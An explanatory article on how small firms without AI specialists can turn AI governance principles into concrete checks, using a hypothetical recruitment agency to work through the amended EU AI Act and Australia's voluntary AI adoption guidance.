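# How small firms without AI specialists turn AI safety principles into working checks

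## What a deployer is and what counts as a check

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A dentist who buys software that reads X-rays is a deployer, and so is a shop with a chatbot on its website. Most organisations that use AI bought the system from someone else, and many employ nobody who understands how it works. Governments still expect them to use it safely, and usually set this out as principles, which are general aims such as "maintain human control" or "be transparent". A principle doesn't specify who should act, what they should do or what standard they should meet, so someone has to turn it into a check before it affects anything in a firm. A check is a task that a named person performs at a set moment, with a standard for passing and a record of the result.

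Most of the principles discussed here come from the EU AI Act, which is binding law, and Australia's voluntary *Guidance for AI adoption* (National Artificial Intelligence Centre, 2025). The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current text.

A hypothetical but ordinary recruitment agency in the EU, with 18 staff, uses AI in three places. A bought tool ranks the CVs from about 300 applications a week. A chatbot on the website answers candidates' questions. The recruiters also write job advertisements with a general-purpose assistant, a chat program that drafts almost any text on request. A clumsy advertisement has to be rewritten, but a bad ranking can keep a qualified person from getting a job. The risk depends more on the use than on the product. The National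 Artificial Intelligence Centre points out that drafting marketing emails with ChatGPT and assessing job applications with it carry different risks, and that each use needs its own governance checks.

### The chain behind a bought tool

The agency's CV tool depends on a series of other companies. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents for links between organisations in the AI industry. They found about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers to businesses that use finished products. They describe the supply chain as a network because one company often has several roles. OpenAI, for instance, develops models and also runs its own chatbot. Their search started from 36 large model developers, so the map shows more links around those firms than around small buyers.

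Five roles matter most for a small buyer. The table applies them to the CV tool, assuming that its maker built it on another company's language model and sells it through a reseller.

| Role | Who it is here | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | The model's training and test results, but few of its eventual uses | The model, its built-in instructions, the terms of access |
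| System developer | The software company that built the ranking tool | Its own design and tests; the model only from outside | How the tool scores CVs, what the screen shows, the instructions for use |
| Supplier | The reseller | The contract, the developer's documents, customers' complaints | Price, support, which documents reach the buyer |
| Deployer | The agency | The applications, the rankings, its own hiring decisions | Whether and how to use the tool, who reviews its output, when to stop |
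| Affected person | The applicant | The outcome, and whatever the agency explains | Their own application; they can also ask questions or complain |

Legal terms divide these roles differently. In the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The software company in the table is therefore the provider, and the reseller is a "distributor". "Instructions for use" are the information the provider gives the deployer about what the system is for and how to use it properly. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system (the Act's category for uses such as sorting CVs) takes on the provider's duties. In *Terms and definitions*, from Australia's Department of Industry, an "AI user" may be an organisation, an individual or another system, and the term means the same as "deployer" only in some contexts.

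No one in an AI supply chain sees all of it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a developer that must explain each of a system's predictions but builds on other companies' models. The developer cannot probe those models as it would its own, so it has to build its explanation from the explanations it receives, and the result becomes less reliable as the chain lengthens. An agency without technical staff is one step further down the chain. Even if it hired a specialist, that person would be no more able to probe the models than the developer is.

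Chatbots and assistants add another difficulty because they work under system prompts, which are standing instructions that take priority over what the user types. The model developer writes some of these instructions, and companies further along the supply chain can add more. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) notes that each party generally sees only its own contribution, and that in some supply chains nobody is well placed to know the full set. The researchers gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six models produced more biased descriptions of the groups when the information was in the system prompt. Placing it there could also push the models' rankings of people for scarce resources further from the baseline. These models are now a generation or more old, and the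 size of the effect may have changed. But whichever model the agency's chatbot uses, it may be following instructions that the agency has never read.

Responsibility for a harm nevertheless tends to fall on the organisation that uses the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why that organisation may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage. Companies further up the supply chain may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from combining several companies' components and appear only once the system is in use. The paper proposes leaving the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the system, but giving the other companies a share that reflects their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

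The agency is at the bottom of the chain, but it has information that the model developer lacks. It knows which applicants it turned away and what the vacancy required, and it can read the CVs. A deployer can therefore check inputs, outputs and decisions, but has to leave the model's internals to those with access to them.

### From a principle to a record

The terms principle, requirement, control, check and record describe the steps from an aim to evidence. People often use them loosely, and a firm that confuses them can believe it has finished when it has barely begun. The example "a human should oversee the system" shows what each term adds.

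As written, the sentence is a principle. Everyone at the agency can agree with it without changing how they work, because it doesn't give anyone a task.

A requirement states who has what duty. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The agency now knows that it cannot leave this duty to the software company or assign oversight to an intern who may not overrule the ranking, but it still does not know what the overseer should do each day.

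A control is a standing arrangement within the firm that puts the requirement into effect. The agency might bar the tool from rejecting anyone and have a recruiter, who is free to ignore the ranking, decide on every rejection. This fits the Australian guidance, which suggests mandatory human review for high-stakes uses, as well as clear points at which a person can pause or override a system. A control changes how the work runs, at least on paper, but recruiters in a hurry can satisfy this one by clicking "confirm" 60 times in a row without considering each candidate.

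A check tests whether the control is working. Suppose that every Friday at noon, before the agency sends its rejection emails, Ines, the senior recruiter, reads 20 of the applications marked for rejection that week. She compares each with the written criteria for the vacancy, without seeing the tool's scores. The check passes if none of the 20 applicants meets the criteria. If any does, Ines holds the emails and a colleague rereads every application marked for rejection that week. This check has a trigger, a person responsible, an action, a standard and a consequence for failure.

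The record is a line in a spreadsheet with the date, the 20 application numbers, the result, what Ines did next and her name. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre advises organisations to document every governance activity so that they can audit and review it later. Without the spreadsheet, nobody could tell after six months whether Ines had done the check on a given Friday.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. Article 26 doesn't determine the number 20, the use of Fridays or the choice of Ines, so the agency had to decide these itself and could have chosen badly.

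### Whether principles guide anyone

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) is an influential criticism of that gap. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that these closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Medicine has made its principles work, at least partly. Mittelstadt asked whether AI development could do the same and found that it lacked four things.

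Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, whereas a private AI developer has duties to its shareholders. Over medicine's long history, scandals forced the profession to spell out what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable account. Medicine also puts its principles into practice through tested methods such as ethics committees, licensing and peer review, and it has sanctions that can take away a negligent doctor's right to work.

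Mittelstadt's argument about vague words is the part most relevant to the agency. He argues that terms like "fairness" win wide agreement because they hide disagreement. One recruiter may call a ranking fair if it puts forward the same proportion of male and female applicants, while another may call it fair if equally qualified applicants have the same chance whatever their sex. Where one sex has a larger share of qualified applicants for a post, no useful ranking can meet both definitions, and the principle does not help the firm choose between them. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle lends no authority to the detailed rules people derive from it, so each step from principle to rule needs its own justification. He also cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built the code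 into their culture and enforced it.

Mittelstadt's statement that AI had no unified legal framework is out of date, because the EU now has one. He was also writing about the people who build AI rather than those who buy it. The lack of methods is, if anything, a bigger problem for buyers, since a recruiter asked to make "oversight" concrete has even less to draw on than a software engineer.

Defenders of principles answer that they are meant to be general, so that they can apply to different systems and to situations no rule-writer foresaw. A precise rule such as "a person reads every output before anyone acts on it" would suit the agency's rejections but would be unworkable for the chatbot, which answers candidates at two in the morning. The principle of human oversight covers both and lets the firm decide what oversight means in each case. Mittelstadt himself grants that vague concepts,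 at their best, allow people to fit requirements to the context. Both sets of rules rely on the same idea. In the Australian guidance, the amount of oversight depends on how autonomous the system is and how much is at stake, and the Act preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

The reply is sound, but it assumes that someone will adapt the principles to the firm. Leaving room for context helps a firm that has someone with the time and knowledge to do this, such as a bank, which employs people to do it.

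### What changes when the firm is small

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003) defines micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) by their staff and finances, and the amended AI Act adopts that definition. An SME has fewer than 250 staff, and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet total of no more than €43 million. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a financial ceiling of €10 million, while a microenterprise has fewer than 10 staff and a ceiling of €2 million. Part-time staff count as fractions, working owners count in full and apprentices do not count. A firm that belongs to a larger group may have to add the group's figures to its own. The agency, with 18 staff, is a small enterprise as long as it stays within the financial limits and has no large parent company. SMEs make up 99% of all businesses, according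 to the European Commission's *SME definition*.

The SME definition is based on size, not expertise, so it includes a start-up with 40 machine-learning engineers but excludes a haulage company with 400 drivers and no engineers. Most of the difficulties described here come from a lack of specialists, and being small makes them worse.

The agency has no machine-learning staff. Outsiders cannot inspect the model's internals anyway, so the lack of staff mainly limits the agency's ability to judge the supplier's claims, such as whether "92% accurate" is a good result or a meaningless one. It has no compliance department either. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for smaller companies, observes that such firms cannot hand many of the AI Act's tasks to a legal department, so management becomes responsible for the use of AI. Yet the guide's reading plan divides its chapters among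 executives, legal and compliance staff, data scientists, IT, controllers and information security, roles that fall to two people at the agency.

Small firms also have little bargaining power. Cen and colleagues warn that where resources are concentrated, a few companies can set the terms of access for everyone else. A bank that spends millions with a supplier can ask for test results or a special contract clause. The agency pays a monthly subscription and will probably get the standard terms. If it dislikes them, its realistic choice is to buy something else.

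The last difference, that one person may fill several roles, is the easiest to overlook because it looks efficient. The Australian guidance recommends a senior leader who answers for AI across the organisation and a specific person accountable for each system. In a firm of 18, these may well be the same person, who perhaps also chose the CV tool and uses it every day. If Ines marked half of this week's applications for rejection herself, she is checking her own work on Friday at noon.

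## What the EU AI Act requires of developers and deployers

The AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. As a deployer, the agency has far fewer duties than a provider, but its size doesn't exempt it from any of them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems, relaxed the duty to train staff and added two bans. According to the independent information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, most guidance still describes the older text, so a small firm that looks up its obligations may well find dates and wording that no longer apply.

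### What applies now and what comes later

Every deployer must support its staff's AI literacy (Article 4), avoid banned practices (Article 5) and disclose certain uses of AI (Article 50). The remaining duties apply only to deployers of high-risk systems. Of the agency's three tools, only the CV ranker is high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

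| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy and the original bans | Both already cover all three tools |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure under Article 50 | The chatbot has to identify itself as AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on using AI to make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI output by systems on sale before August 2026 | The maker of the writing assistant has to mark its output |
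| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including recruitment | The agency's main duties for the CV tool begin |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Nothing, though a dentist with X-ray software should take note |

The legislators postponed the dates for the high-risk rules because technical standards, official guidance and many national authorities were late. The delay for recruitment tools is 16 months.

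The amended Article 111 is less noticed than these dates but could matter more to the agency. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The rule covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. If the CV tool has been on sale since 2025 and its developer does not change the design after 2 December 2027, then on the article's wording the agency would have no high-risk duties for it. According to the recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of a law), one copy sold before the date is enough to cover later copies of the same type and model.

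Relying on this exemption would be risky, because developers update commercial software often and a "significant change" could end it. A recital of the original Act equates that term with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider's first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. This test is awkward to apply to a tool from 2025, which may never have had such an assessment. The agency cannot tell from outside whether an update meets the test, so it would have to ask the developer after each major update. Data protection and discrimination law apply to the tool even if it is exempt.

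### Duties that do not depend on high risk

Article 4 is the provision older guides are most likely to misstate, because its wording has changed. Osborne Clarke prints both versions. The old one required firms to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who work with AI for them. The new one requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that firms don't have to guarantee a specific level in any individual. Both versions require firms to consider what their people already know, where they use the system and on whom. The legislators said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and placed an extra burden on smaller ones in particular.

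Under the old wording, an inspector could have asked whether the recruiters knew enough, but the question now is what the agency did to help them learn. An agency that introduced the CV tool without explaining it to anyone would fail under either version. A short session on what the ranking means, with examples of bad rankings, would probably count under the new one. The softer wording matters less than it seems for the CV tool, because from December 2027 Article 26 will require whoever oversees the tool to have the necessary competence and training, and the Omnibus did not change that wording.

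Most of the bans in Article 5 concern practices unlikely in an ordinary office, such as scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database, but two are relevant to recruitment. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and AI that uses biometric data to deduce a person's race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation. The first ban very probably makes video-interview software that scores a candidate's enthusiasm from face and voice illegal. The agency is unlikely to seek out such a product, but it might receive one as a new feature in software it already pays for.

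Article 50 contains four disclosure duties, two for providers and two for deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a chatbot's provider must tell visitors they are talking to a machine. The provider has to build this notice into the product. If the agency rents a finished chatbot from a software company, that company is responsible for the notice. If the agency had a freelancer build one on a language model and launched it under the agency's name, the agency is the provider and is responsible for the notice. It is less clear who the provider is when the agency has merely renamed a rented chatbot "Anna", because the Commission's example of a firm that becomes a provider involves both modifying and renaming the system.

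Anyone at the agency can check the notice, whoever is responsible for it, by opening the website as a first-time visitor would. The notice must appear by the start of each session, in a form that people, including those with disabilities, can notice and understand. A line in the terms of use or behind several menus does not meet this requirement. The provider may omit the notice only if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with a machine. No notice is required when a recruiter drafts an email with the assistant, reviews it properly and sends it, because the candidate is then dealing with the recruiter.

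Article 50 requires deployers themselves to tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating, and to disclose the use of AI in certain published content. Text needs a label if AI generated or altered it and the firm publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission says this duty does not cover ordinary advertising copy unless the copy makes claims about matters such as health or consumer safety, and the same should apply to a job advertisement. A post on the agency's blog about falling wages in nursing might need a label. The agency could publish it without one if it took editorial responsibility and a person who knows the subject had reviewed the post and checked its facts, not just its spelling.

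Pictures carry more risk than text. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, extends this to things that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic picture of a team in an office that the client does not have could therefore need a visible label. The hidden mark that the image generator's provider adds does not meet the agency's own duty to label the picture.

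### Provider and deployer duties for a high-risk system

Articles 9 to 17 contain the provider's main duties for a high-risk system, and Article 26 contains most of the deployer's. The table lists them side by side, grouped by principle.

| Principle | The provider must | The deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, estimate and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk (26(1), 26(5)) |
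| Data quality | Use relevant and representative data for training and testing, and examine it for bias (10) | Make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative (26(4)) |
| Documentation | Write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it current (11) | Use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment it has to do (26(9)) |
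| Record-keeping | Build in automatic logging (12) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (26(6)) |
| Transparency | Supply instructions that deployers can understand (13) | Inform workers and affected people, and explain decisions on request (26(7), 26(11), 86) |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it (14) | Assign competent people with authority and support (26(2)) |
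| Accuracy and security | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy (15) | Report relevant problems to the provider (26(5)) |
| Accountability | Run a quality management system, assess conformity, apply the CE marking and register the system (16, 17) | Cooperate with the authorities (26(12)) and, in some cases, assess the impact on fundamental rights (27) |

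In most rows the deployer relies on something the provider has made. If the instructions are vague or the logging is poor, the agency will struggle to meet its own duty, however careful it is. The CE marking on a recruitment tool offers less reassurance than a buyer might expect, because the provider assesses its own product and no outside body has to test it.

### Article 26 at the agency

Article 26 requires the agency to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it follows the CV tool's instructions for use. Suppose those instructions limit the tool to office jobs, and a client asks the agency to find welders. If a recruiter runs the welders' applications through the tool, the agency is using it outside the instructions. To prevent this, a firm of 18 could use a setting that blocks other job types, or add a line to the form that recruiters fill in for each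 new vacancy.

Article 26 also entitles the overseer to support, which in a small firm mostly means time. An hour on Friday isn't enough for Ines to deal with 300 applications.

The duty on input data applies only as far as the deployer controls the data. The agency controls the job criteria its recruiters enter and the files they upload, but not who applies or what applicants write about themselves. If a recruiter pastes in last year's version of a vacancy, the tool may work correctly but rank applicants against the wrong criteria.

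A firm usually has to know who belongs to an ethnic group to find out whether the tool disadvantages that group, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access, record why they needed the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A small agency without a data specialist will find these conditions hard to meet. The article expressly creates no obligation to test for bias.

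The agency's most urgent legal duties could arise from monitoring. Suppose that Ines finds five qualified people among the 20 rejections she reads one Friday, and four of them have a gap in their CV for parental leave. The agency then has reason to think that the tool may threaten fundamental rights even when used according to its instructions. It must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products) without undue delay. It must also suspend its use of the tool. Recruiters would then have to read 300 applications a week themselves, so the agency needs to plan for this in advance.

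A deployer must follow a stricter procedure after a "serious incident". It must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Act's definition covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a ranking tool could therefore be a serious incident, even though the agency's staff would not call it one.

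The six-month minimum applies only to logs that the system generates automatically and that are under the deployer's control. If the CV tool runs on the provider's servers, most of the logs are probably there, and the Act requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months too. The agency should know who has the logs and how to get a copy. Ines's spreadsheet is not a log in this sense, and Article 26 sets no retention period for it.

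Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The agency's CV tool ranks outsiders, so this duty may not arise, but it would if the agency ranked its own staff for a promotion, or temporary workers whom it employs and places with clients. National law can give workers stronger rights than the Act does. A separate rule covers the applicants. It requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system on the Act's list makes or helps make decisions about them. According to the European Commission, a firm may combine this notice with the one under Article 50. If candidates apply through the chatbot, a single message could tell them that they are talking to AI and that software will help rank their application.

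Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. It applies where a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The agency might tell a rejected applicant that software ranked the applications, that a recruiter then compared hers with four written criteria, and that she lacked the licence the vacancy required. It can write this without knowing how the model weighs words, provided that a recruiter did make the comparison. If the recruiters instead reject everyone below a certain rank, the main element of the decision is a score that nobody at the agency can explain.

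It is debatable when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. The more natural reading is that applicants can rely on the right from December 2027. Article 86 adds nothing where other EU law already gives the same right, as data protection law does for some fully automated decisions.

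### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25(1) describes three ways a deployer of a bought system can become subject to the provider's duties, all of which could happen at the agency.

The agency might put its own name on the CV tool, for example by offering clients a branded ranking portal. The agency and the developer may agree in their white-label contract to divide the obligations differently, so its wording matters.

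The agency might also make a substantial modification to the tool. If it paid a freelancer to retrain the ranking on the agency's past hires, the developer would probably not have foreseen or assessed the change. Adjusting a setting the developer provides, such as the weight given to experience, should not count as a substantial modification.

The remaining way for a firm to become the provider of a high-risk system is to change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a recruiter at an agency might paste 40 CVs into a writing assistant and ask for the best five. If the assistant's maker did not intend it for hiring, the agency has arguably given a general-purpose product a high-risk purpose and become its provider. This takes no programming or purchase, and the agency's owner may never hear of it. The Commission has yet to issue the guidelines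 on Article 25 that could settle whether a single afternoon's use is enough.

An 18-person firm could hardly carry out the resulting duties, which include a risk management system, technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to help by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and by giving access for testing. But the provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The maker of a general-purpose assistant has good reason to include that condition in its terms, and the agency would then have to document the model without the maker's cooperation. It would be much easier for the agency to prohibit staff from entering CVs into the assistant.

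### Who has to assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it will affect, what harm it could cause, who will oversee it and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

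The duty to carry out the assessment under Article 27 falls on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The agency belongs to none of these groups. Some commercial guides wrongly say that employers must carry out the assessment, an easy mistake because recruitment and credit scoring are on the same list of high-risk uses. Article 27 names the credit and insurance uses from that list, but not recruitment. The agency would need to reconsider whether the duty applies if it took over job placement for a public employment service.

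It probably does have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it systematically evaluates people with software. This assessment is a separate document with its own rules, but the CV tool's instructions for use should supply much of the technical information. Deployers that must carry out both assessments may now refer from one to the other instead of repeating information.

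### What being small changes

Small companies lobbied for lighter rules. The trade association ACT says in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that its members regarded the high-risk duties as disproportionate for small companies. ACT welcomes the Omnibus for addressing several of their concerns.

Most of that relief goes to small providers. They may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create. The Act also lets them scale their quality management system to their size. Those without partner or linked companies may meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way, an option only microenterprises had before the Omnibus. Small firms also get priority access to the AI Office's planned regulatory sandbox, where developers test new systems under supervision. The agency doesn't develop AI systems, so none of this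 helps it directly, but it may benefit if a small developer can afford to stay in the market.

A small deployer gets less help. The Commission and national governments must support its AI literacy efforts, and national authorities may offer it guidance and advice. Article 26 applies in full even to a firm of 18 people, which must still keep its logs for at least six months.

The clearest benefit that small deployers share is a lower ceiling on fines. The maximum for breaching Article 26 or Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *AI Transparency* (2026). If the agency has a turnover of €3 million, it could be fined at most €90,000. For a banned practice the figures are €35 million or 7%, so the agency's limit would be €210,000. Governments also have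 to consider an SME's economic viability when they set penalties. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 4, so the penalty for neglecting AI literacy depends on national law.

### The guidance available by December 2026

The guidelines on Article 50 are the most useful finished document for a deployer. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. By 5 November the Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. There is also a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated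 content, which has about 190 signatories according to McCann FitzGerald. A firm that signs can point to the code to show how it complies, but an agency that publishes only an occasional blog post has little reason to sign.

There is much less guidance on the high-risk duties. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which are the ones the agency would need most. By early December there was no sign of them, or of the questionnaire for fundamental rights assessments that the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, has to develop. The Commission also has to publish practical examples for AI literacy, and joint guidelines with the EU's data protection authorities were still in preparation in July.

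The technical standards are mainly for providers. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can presume that it meets the matching requirement of the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference. The European Parliament and Council cited the delay in these standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and it is unclear how many were ready by December. Until the standards exist, the agency has no agreed benchmark for testing a developer's claim that its tool is "AI Act compliant", and the developer has none to support it.

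### Whether the duties fall on the right people

The argument for putting most duties on developers is that they know the system. The developer of the CV tool chose the training data, can test the ranking on thousands of applications and can correct a fault for every customer at once. If each of 500 customers had to look for the same fault, most would miss it and the rest would duplicate work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives this view some support by explaining why the user of a system may not know about a risk that arose further up the supply chain.

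The opposing argument is that deployers know the setting. Recital 93 of the original Act describes them as best placed to understand how a system will work in practice and to spot risks that the developer did not foresee. The Omnibus adds that harmful bias can also result from what deployers do. A developer cannot know that the agency has started to recruit welders, or that its recruiters no longer read below the tenth name.

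Dividing duties according to what each company knows does not answer ACT's objection, which is about how much work a small company can handle, whether it sells or buys the AI system. A developer with six staff may know its product thoroughly and still be unable to document it to the standard expected of a large company.

On paper, the Act largely assigns duties to the party with the relevant knowledge. The provider is responsible for design, training data and testing, and the deployer for staffing, use and notices. Several of the deployer's duties are also limited to the input data and logs it controls. The agency therefore has less responsibility under the Act than it would under the proposal in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which would leave the main responsibility with the deployer.

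The division works less well for problems that neither side can see alone, most obviously bias. If 4% of applicants mention a disability, the agency receives about 12 such applications a week, spread over different vacancies, and a few bad rankings among them could easily be chance. The developer can pool data from all its customers, but it may never learn which of the rejected applicants could have done the job. To connect the two, the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and deployers to report relevant problems, but this reporting depends on a recruiter noticing a pattern in about a dozen CVs.

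The Act also does more to make the companies that build AI systems share information with each other than with deployers. Since the Omnibus, a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system can face a fine if it fails to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the provider. A deployer has no right to such an agreement. It receives the instructions for use, which must describe the system's limitations, but the technical documentation stays with the provider and the authorities. The agency could demand that documentation from the developer if it put its own brand on the CV tool, but as an ordinary customer it can only ask for it.

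## What Australian guidance asks of deployers

Australia has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. A firm there that buys a CV-ranking tool can choose whether to follow the government's AI guidance, but it must obey general laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination, which apply whether or not it uses software. If the recruitment agency were in Brisbane, no regulator could fine it for ignoring the guidance, but a rejected applicant could still bring a discrimination claim.

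### From ten guardrails to six practices

The guidance began as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which contained ten "guardrails", or recommended practices, mainly for deployers. At the same time, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reports in *Australia*. Firms could therefore treat the voluntary version as practice for a coming law, but that law was never passed. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) instead describes existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

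In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre updated the standard as the *Guidance for AI adoption*, which has six practices instead of the ten guardrails. Accountability, risk management and human control remained separate practices. The centre merged data protection with testing, and combined complaints about AI decisions with the wider task of consulting the people affected. Informing users, sharing information along the supply chain and keeping records became one practice, "Share essential information".

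The centre had promised from the start to extend the standard to developers, and it also had a year of feedback. Organisations already advanced in AI liked being able to compare their own procedures with the standard, but most of the industry, particularly small firms, wanted shorter guidance that was easier to act on. Some asked for more help with buying AI systems and labelling AI-made content. The centre also cited a survey in which far more organisations agreed with statements about ethical AI than had put the matching practices in place.

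Only one of the two versions is much simpler than the 2024 standard. *Foundations*, for organisations new to AI, has 30 short actions on six pages. The *Implementation guidance*, for governance professionals and technical experts, has 74 numbered items, one of them with 11 parts, and incorporates all the practices of that standard. A table at the back matches old paragraphs to new ones, but some of the new paragraphs it lists don't exist. It lists 3.5.2 and 4.6.1, for example, although practice 3 ends at 3.4.6 and practice 4 at 4.4.1.

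### The 30 actions in *Foundations*

*Foundations* divides its actions into 13 for "getting started" and 17 "next steps".

| Practice | Getting started | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Appoint a senior leader to own AI governance; write an AI policy | Name an accountable person for each system; train the accountable people; clarify who is responsible for what along the supply chain; expand the policy into a governance framework |
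| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Assess whom the AI systems may affect and how; let people report problems and challenge decisions | Involve staff, customers and others early and throughout; look for patterns in their feedback |
| 3. Measure and manage risks | Screen AI uses for risk | Adapt risk management to different types of AI; assess the risks of each use; match controls to the risk; investigate incidents and learn from them |
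| 4. Share essential information | Keep an AI register; disclose the use of AI | Explain what each system can and cannot do; share information along the supply chain; set up ways to explain outcomes |
| 5. Test and monitor | Ask the supplier for proof of testing; test before use; monitor during use; extend data and security rules to AI | Try to break the system; consider independent testing |
| 6. Maintain human control | Ensure meaningful oversight; build in points where people can pause or override the system | Train the overseers; keep another way to perform critical functions |

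The National Artificial Intelligence Centre wants firms to start on all six practices at once and add further actions as their use of AI grows. At the Brisbane agency, the owner would be accountable for the agency's use of AI and write a short policy, which could ban staff from pasting CVs into the writing assistant. The register would list the three known tools and any AI features inside the agency's other software. The agency would tell applicants on its website that software ranks their applications and whom to contact to challenge the result.

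Two of the centre's examples resemble the agency's situation. The centre warns that a biased shortlisting tool could reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices. It also describes a chatbot as low-risk if it answers simple questions during business hours, when a staff member can watch it, but riskier if it answers harder questions around the clock with nobody watching. The agency could increase the risk by extending its chatbot's hours, without changing the software.

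None of the 30 actions is a check as written. "Ask for proof" comes closest because it states what to do and when (at purchase), but the agency would still have to decide who asks and what proof is good enough. "Monitor your system after you deploy it" does not specify who monitors, how often, or what result should cause concern.

### What the order implies

The guidance lists oversight as a "getting started" action, but training the overseers and naming an accountable person for each system are next steps. A firm could therefore complete every "getting started" action and still put a recruiter in charge of a CV tool that nobody had explained to her. In the EU, this would breach Article 26 once the high-risk rules apply to recruitment.

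The order makes sense for many firms. A café that uses a chat program to write its menu doesn't need trained overseers, and its owner might give up on a list of 30 actions with no starting point. An 18-person firm also loses little by appointing system owners later, since one person would probably fill both roles.

But the two columns are based on a firm's experience with AI, while the risk depends on what the firm uses AI for. An agency whose first AI purchase is a tool that ranks CVs is new to AI but already has a high-stakes system. *Foundations* offers some protection, because the screening questions should flag the tool and the centre suggests mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions. However, *Foundations* does not tell a firm with a flagged system to bring the training forward.

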